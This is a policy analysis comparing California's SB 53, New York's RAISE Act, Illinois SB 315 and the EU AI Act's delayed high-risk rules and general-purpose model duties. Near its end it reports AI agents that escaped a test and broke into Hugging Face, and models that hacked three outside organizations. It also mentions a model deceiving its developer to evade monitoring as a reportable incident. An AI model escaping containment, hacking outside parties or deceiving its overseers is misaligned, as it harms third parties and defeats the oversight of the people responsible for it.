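Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized it for applying strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone.

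Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so his objection about size does not explain the decision. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what developers have to do. Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53's opening findings cite the expert report he commissioned after the veto.

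| SB 1047 | What happened to it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Kept |
| Training cost above $100 million | Replaced, for the heavier duties, by yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety protocol | Kept, as a published framework |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, with a 15-day deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept |
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Kept, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
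| CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | Kept, if the legislature funds it |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Dropped |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audits | Dropped |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Dropped; the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year |

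The ban and the duty of care would have let the state argue in court that a company's safety work was not good enough. Under SB 53, the state is mostly limited to arguing that a company failed to publish or report something, made a misleading statement, or broke its own rules.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, has two levels of duties. Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

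Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models used only internally. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

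Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

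SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job deals with the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A covered employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

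Only large developers face the $1 million penalties. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Even for the smallest developer that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### When a company weakens its framework

SB 53 lets a developer change its own framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The safety practices that SB 53 enforces can therefore become weaker without any change to the law.

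Suppose a company's framework promises that before every new model is released, outside testers will check whether it could help someone with biological weapons. The company has a model ready, but the tests would take six weeks and a rival is about to launch.

If the company releases the model without the tests, it breaks its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If it claims that testers checked the model, it also breaks the ban on materially false statements.

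The company can avoid most of this by changing the framework first. It could remove the promise on March 1 and release the model on March 2, and it would have until March 31 to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. Customers might use the model for four weeks before learning that the promise was gone. They could get a hint on March 2, because the company must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in the report that accompanies the model.

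The state cannot reject the company's justification just because it is weak, so "Our competitors do not do this" would probably be enough. The new framework would still have to describe the company's approach to outside testing, but a policy of using outside testers only when the company sees a need might qualify. The attorney general would have a better case if the company gave a false reason, such as claiming that its own tests had found no danger when they had found one. A covered employee who knew about the results could report them without losing their job.

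So the clause makes it public when a company drops a promise, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so. Publicity may deter a company that sells to hospitals, banks and governments, and it gives legislators a record of which promises companies dropped and why. It will deter much less if several companies drop the same promise at about the same time. But if the law had frozen each framework in place, companies would have had a strong reason to promise very little in their first one.

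### Federal standards in place of state reports

Another clause lets a developer meet California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Office of Emergency Services has designated. The office may designate one if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that wants to use this option must tell the office.

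For example, the Commerce Department might issue voluntary guidance asking developers to report serious incidents to the federal government within ten days. If California designated the guidance, a developer could opt in and stop reporting to the state. The ten-day deadline would then bind that developer under state law, and California could sue a large developer for missing it. If a later administration extended the deadline to 60 days, California would have to withdraw the designation, and its own 15-day reporting duty would return.

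This clause weakens the complaint that state reporting duplicates federal work, without making the state law depend on the federal government. But the office may refuse to designate anything, and the clause covers only incident reports, so large developers would still have to meet California's framework requirements. California would also have no automatic right to copies of reports sent to the federal government.

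New York closed that last gap by requiring developers to send the state a copy at the same time. It also set a 72-hour deadline, so the ten-day guidance would probably not qualify there. In the version the Illinois Senate passed, a federal standard could replace the whole state law only if it also required equivalent outside audits, and no federal law requires them.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as an incident if this clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody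 was hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would rewrite it. She said it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often make such deals, and lawmakers pass the agreed changes as a "chapter amendment" early the next year. Hochul signed the amendment to this bill on March 27, 2026.

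The amendment replaced almost all of the bill's text. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky models, lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced New York's definition of an incident with California's narrower one. It also delayed the start date from about March 2026, 90 days after the act became law, to January 1, 2027.

The final act is still stricter than SB 53 in several ways, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay the office's costs. They must also describe their safety practices "in detail". The office can write regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements, so the act could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. A future governor could also use this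 power to treat developers more leniently.

New York's law does not include whistleblower protection. It also does not require outside audits, although the original bill did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California lawmakers had also removed an audit requirement, which would have started later, from a draft of SB 53. By the end of 2025, attempts to require outside audits had failed in three bills.

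### Illinois adds the audit

The Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, a frontier AI safety bill, on May 27, 2026 (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Registration and whistleblower protection begin on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Opponents can therefore ask for changes during a full legislative session before the framework and audit requirements take effect.

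The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the Senate passed, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and examines the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

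The Illinois audit tests whether companies follow "their own standards", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor should catch the company in the earlier example if it secretly skipped its outside tests, but could find it fully compliant if it had removed the promise first. The audit therefore does little to stop companies from openly withdrawing their promises.

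Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was introduced in February. That version would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 requires similar documents but does not give developers this protection.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as first passed | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315, as the Senate passed it |
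|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

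Each new state law has been stricter than SB 53 about reporting and checking. None has brought back SB 1047's ban or its duty of care, and the one legislature that passed a similar ban removed it before it took effect. The states have converged on letting companies set their own safety standards and requiring them to disclose those standards. Illinois also requires companies to prove that they follow them.

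The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reports that state lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Developers therefore have little chance of avoiding the laws by leaving those states. Congress could still override the laws, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would.

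### California's rules for auditors

California took up AI audits again on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that could bias them. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

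Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*), though an audit can help a company limit its liability. Illinois does require audits, but it regulates who may perform them less than California does. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but SB 53 largely allows it to do so for now.

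Nine days later, Newsom went further with Executive Order N-9-26, in which he brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws. He also raised the possibility of verifiers inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch", which resembles the shutdown requirement in the bill he vetoed in 2024. These are only proposals so far. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can revoke the order.

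### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws that developers have had to obey so far. Most leading companies already had a safety framework, and Anthropic posted a separate one for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Under the law, a large developer can now be sued for ignoring its published framework.

An early dispute showed how hard that might be to prove. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said it had complied because the safeguards applied only under conditions the model did not meet. Both sides were interpreting OpenAI's own wording. A company that writes its own rules can leave room for this kind of defense, and the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the stricter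 reading was right.

California's attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026, though the office could be investigating privately.

Incident reports will not settle the question soon, because California's first anonymized summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California reports no incidents, that could mean nothing serious happened, companies failed to report, or the events fell outside the law's narrow definition.

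### What companies and investors said

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. A year later it asked Newsom to let developers meet California's requirements through federal or European commitments, and after he signed SB 53, it welcomed the bill's route to federal standards. It spoke in favor of the RAISE Act in December 2025. In September 2026 it supported SB 813 and AB 1405 and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported.

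Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and got many of them. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it and later supported the RAISE Act.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, although about a month earlier it had started a political committee to support California candidates who favor lighter AI regulation. Google left much of the public argument over SB 53 to trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill.

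The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has changed its position the least. It campaigned against SB 1047, and it criticized SB 53 for regulating how companies develop AI, which it said would hurt start-ups. Leading the Future, a political committee the firm funds, chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. OpenAI supported the act, but its president also backs the committee, so not all of the company's leaders welcomed such laws.

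These changes are weaker evidence of the companies' views on regulation than they seem. OpenAI could consistently oppose a bill that might have blocked a release and accept one that requires documents it already publishes. A large developer also benefits when the law makes its rivals publish the same documents. Trade groups with many smaller members have less to gain, and the Business Software Alliance opposed even California's auditor laws. It said they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing.

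## The EU's delay of its high-risk rules

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before the first of them were due to start. These duties apply to uses of AI such as sorting CVs, grading exams and assessing loan applications, not to frontier models as such. The delay is still useful evidence of how durable the EU's frontier-model rules are, because those rules are in the same statute and need the same institutions to defend them.

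### The original timetable

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages over the next three years.

| Date in the 2024 Act | What was due to start | What the Digital Omnibus did to the date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; staff training in AI | Nothing |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for GPAI models; deadline for member states to name their regulators | Nothing |
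| August 2, 2026 | High-risk duties for listed uses | Moved to December 2, 2027 |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including labels on deepfakes | Kept, with four more months for existing systems to mark their output |
| August 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved to August 2, 2028 |

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. It must also show that the system meets these requirements before selling it.

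### Why the 2026 date came under pressure

The Act states many of these requirements in general terms. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative". A company selling a CV-ranking tool has to work out what that means for applicants of different ages and backgrounds. Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to defend its own method.

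The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, and they missed that date. Some governments were also late in naming regulators. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, a guide written after the Omnibus, still describes Romania's telecoms regulator as the proposed authority, a year after the deadline for naming one. The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. That guidance was still a draft when the Omnibus became law in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

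Companies had been asking for a delay well before that. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, signed an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. That week, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause in June 2025, and France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay the day before the Commission published its proposal.

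Much of the political support for a delay came from the Draghi report. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, wrote it for the Commission in September 2024. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity mainly because it had produced few large technology companies, and he counted complicated and overlapping digital rules among the causes. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act until the EU understood its drawbacks better. *Bilanciare competitività e tutele nel Digital Omnibus sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Manis, 2026) describes the Omnibus as continuing the report's approach.

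Draghi's argument is weaker for the high-risk duties than for EU regulation in general. Europe's technology gap is decades old and these duties had never applied, so they cannot have caused it. They could still have made it worse if investors avoided European start-ups because they expected the duties to raise costs later. In his report, Draghi also blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and a fragmented market, none of which a delay to the AI Act would fix.

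### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025. The duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, and the duties for regulated products 12 months after that decision, according to AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act delay*. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would have started on December 2, 2027, for listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

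The Council settled its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, and two Parliament committees adopted theirs five days later, according to EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service. The full Parliament approved its position on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. InfoCom's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026), a Greek report on the vote, lists Parliament's main changes: fixed dates, a ban on "nudifier" apps that make fake nude images of real people, and lighter duties for products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

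Disagreement over how to treat those products nearly stopped the deal. Some negotiators argued that applying the AI Act on top of existing safety law would regulate the same product twice, and talks broke down over this in late April, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update*. The dates were not the problem. August was close by then, and CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had warned that if negotiators missed that deadline, the duties would become enforceable and lawmakers might later have to pardon companies that had broken them.

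Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on May 7. It removed only machinery from the AI Act's direct control, leaving medical devices, toys and the other product groups under it. Parliament gave final approval on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). The bill had lost 146 votes in favor since March, but votes against it rose by only 12, so most of the change was in abstentions. The Council approved the text on June 29, and it entered into force on July 27, 250 days after the Commission proposed it.

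| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When support was ready, with a latest date for each group | The latest dates, whether or not support is ready |
| Systems for listed uses that their makers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
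| Marking of output by existing generators | By February 2, 2027 | By December 2, 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to machinery law |
| New bans | None | Two |

Parliament and the Council made the proposal stricter on most of these points. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the Commission's plan to let a company leave its own hiring tool off the public register if the company decided the tool was not high-risk. Under the final text, the company must still register the tool, so a regulator can find it and ask for the company's reasoning.

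By choosing fixed dates, lawmakers gave companies the longest delay that the Commission had offered. The Commission's proposal would have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready, but no later than the same final dates. If the Commission had found them ready on March 1, 2027, the duties for hiring tools would have started on September 1 under its proposal. Under the final text they start on December 2, three months later. Fixed dates also let companies plan their budgets without guessing when the Commission would declare the standards finished, and nobody could lobby the Commission over that decision.

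### Delay, dilution and addition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the Omnibus as published in the Official Journal, and it contains all three kinds of change.

The new high-risk dates are the main delay. Member states also have until August 2, 2027, a year longer than before, to open regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under official supervision. The EU gave providers of image, text and audio generators that were on the market before August 2, 2026, until December 2, 2026, to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect.

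The high-risk delay also has a permanent effect because it lets more systems qualify for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The 2024 Act contained the same exemption, but the Omnibus made the cut-off 16 months later for listed uses. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply. Now its maker can keep selling it after the duties begin without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so it covers new copies as well as old ones.

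*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warning that such a tool "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and replacing the model inside a hiring tool would probably count. A company could also avoid an update to keep the exemption, leaving employers with an older and possibly worse tool. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

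Several other changes dilute the Act:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient knowledge of AI. They have to take measures that support it.
- AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Fewer products will therefore be high-risk.
- Small and medium-sized firms can use simpler documents, and so can "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. Maximum fines for small mid-caps also fall. For a firm with €100 million in annual turnover, the limit for breaking a high-risk duty drops from €15 million to €3 million.
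- Companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in a wider range of AI systems, if this is strictly necessary. This loosens data protection, though it could also help them find discrimination.

Machinery is harder to classify. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, which must apply by August 2, 2028. If it does this well and on time, a factory robot will have to meet about the same requirements under one law instead of two. If it is late, then even without a further vote, AI in machinery will have weaker rules than AI in a lift or a toy.

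From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic, nonconsensual intimate images of identifiable people. A general image generator breaks the ban if people can readily and repeatedly produce such images with it and its maker has not taken reasonable steps to stop them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

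Enforcement became more centralized. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose AI model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For example, it would supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while national regulators would supervise a German firm's hiring tool built on the same model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. Lawmakers promised it "adequate resources" but did not specify an amount.

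So a large developer can no longer benefit from a lenient regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. But if the Commission becomes reluctant to enforce the Act against these systems, national regulators cannot take over. They can only ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

### Repair or deregulation

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, presented the delay as a fix, saying on the day of the proposal, "This is not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the Omnibus gave companies legal certainty and kept the Act's basic structure, InfoCom reported. The German lawyer Joerg Heidrich was less enthusiastic about the package but thought the delay was inevitable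 because the August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*).

Parliament's other lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, described the same text differently. She told entrepreneurs that lawmakers were pausing the AI Act and cutting red tape, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report. Critics on the left agreed with her description but disliked the changes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, told Soares that the new dates gave companies a reason to rush their riskiest systems onto the market before then.

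The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the EU's simplification packages came from lobbyists' wish lists. By their count, 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with NGOs. These figures show who had access, but they are weaker evidence of influence, because business groups would probably ask for more meetings about rules that apply to businesses, whatever the Commission later did.

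A third group thought the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry complained the wider simplification drive was too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far.

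The late standards are a good reason for a delay, but they do not explain the rest of the package. The narrower definition of a safety component and the lower fines for mid-sized firms would have weakened the Act even if every standard had arrived on time. These changes are deregulation, though a fairly small amount of it. The package also added two bans and gave the AI Office powers to search offices, which suggests that the EU was not trying to dismantle the Act.

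The permanent exemption is the critics' best point, because lawmakers could have avoided it by moving the starting date and leaving the cut-off for existing systems at August 2, 2026. Anything sold after that date would then eventually have had to comply. Although makers would have objected to designing products before they knew the standards, they had known the Act's requirements since 2024 and would have had until December 2027 to adjust.

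The delay also saved money for companies that had bet on it and not prepared. In late April, the National Law Review was still advising firms to build their compliance programs because the August deadline remained the law. Firms that followed this advice paid for work they did not yet need, so more companies may bet on a delay the next time a deadline approaches.

### What has followed

The critics also claim that one delay makes another more likely, and some EU precedents support them. In 2024 and again in 2025, the EU postponed its law against imports linked to deforestation. In April 2025 it agreed to delay its rules on corporate sustainability reporting, and it then rewrote them to exempt most of the companies they had covered.

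The Commission has also continued to simplify rules in other areas, proposing six omnibus packages in the year to July 31, 2026, on subjects from food safety to taxation. It expects these and related measures to save €13 billion a year in administrative costs (The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*). It is also reviewing how its digital laws work together, and this "digital fitness check" could lead to new proposals to amend the AI Act.

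The data protection half of the Digital Omnibus was still before the Council in September 2026. One amendment would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data when they develop or operate AI, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Max Schrems of the privacy group NOYB called this "digital expropriation" and said a majority of member states probably supported it. If the amendment passes, it will remove a constraint on AI developers without changing the AI Act. But the Commission proposed this half on the same day as the AI half, so the proposal is poor evidence that the AI delay led to further demands.

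Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies on November 20 not to plan for a second delay, because lawmakers had chosen fixed dates. That is sensible advice for a compliance department, but it is weak evidence that there won't be another delay, since the 2024 Act also had fixed dates and they did not hold once the standards were late.

Whether the new dates hold will therefore depend heavily on work due in 2027. The Commission must publish guidelines by August 1 on how the Act fits with existing product laws, and decide by August 2 which duties to limit for products those laws already cover. The standards bodies must also finish their standards. If they are late again, companies will have the same argument for delay that they had in 2025, and it will be more pressing because the duties will now start on fixed dates whether or not the standards exist.

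If a second Omnibus took as long as the first, it would have to be proposed by late March 2027 to take effect before the duties for listed uses begin in December. A bill that changed only the dates could be proposed much later, since the sustainability delay took about seven weeks from proposal to final approval. Companies may therefore not know until the autumn of 2027 whether the duties will start on schedule.

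## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The original 2024 Act set both dates, and the Digital Omnibus left them unchanged when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The clearest difference between the two sets of duties is that developers of GPAI models had a code of practice to follow and a single regulator, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for technical standards and, in some countries, for a regulator.

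### What developers must do

Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

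The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce these risks and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

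Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, under a transitional rule reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Leading developers replace their models within months, and each new model has to comply from its release, so the extra time matters less than the two-year period suggests. The 2027 deadline is the only major GPAI date still to come, and therefore the only one that lawmakers could still postpone.

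### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how many tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, supplies much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and about 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The Code came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline of May 2. The Commission confirmed its approval on August 1, the day before the duties began, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025).

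The Code of Practice's chapters on transparency and copyright contain one commitment each and apply to all developers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that it concerns only 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it identifies the risks, assesses them using tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it set in advance. If they are not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It normally has to use independent outside evaluators, and it must give the AI Office a report on the model, usually by the time of release. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for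 a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

As under SB 53, the company decides how much risk is acceptable and can change its framework later. The AI Office has more power to question those decisions than California does. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code has a framework that allows a release only if outside testers find that the model gives novices no serious help in making a pathogen, and the testers find that it does give serious help. The developer could drop that condition, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, which could conclude that the developer was no longer meeting its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk.

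Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April. No leading developer had withdrawn; eight little-known firms had left and one had joined. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other two for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta signed none of the chapters, and no Chinese developer is on the list.

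Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. The European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Meta, which did not sign, has to show compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and so does xAI on transparency and copyright. Following the Code has less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, because only the standard creates a presumption of compliance.

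### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not investigate or fine developers under these rules for the first year, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

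The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about three to eight safety staff for each company the safety chapter is thought to cover, and any of these companies can assign more people than that to a single model.

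### The first requests

Two incidents became public shortly before the enforcement powers began. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. By July 31, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

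The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the office.

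Companies probably had to answer the requests, although the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 of the Act, which covers GPAI models, requires developers to supply what the Commission asks for, and *KI-Angriffe* (2026), by the German news agency dpa, also calls the requests binding. The title leaves some doubt because a company may ignore a simple request when the AI Office is supervising certain AI systems rather than models, as Mondaq explains.

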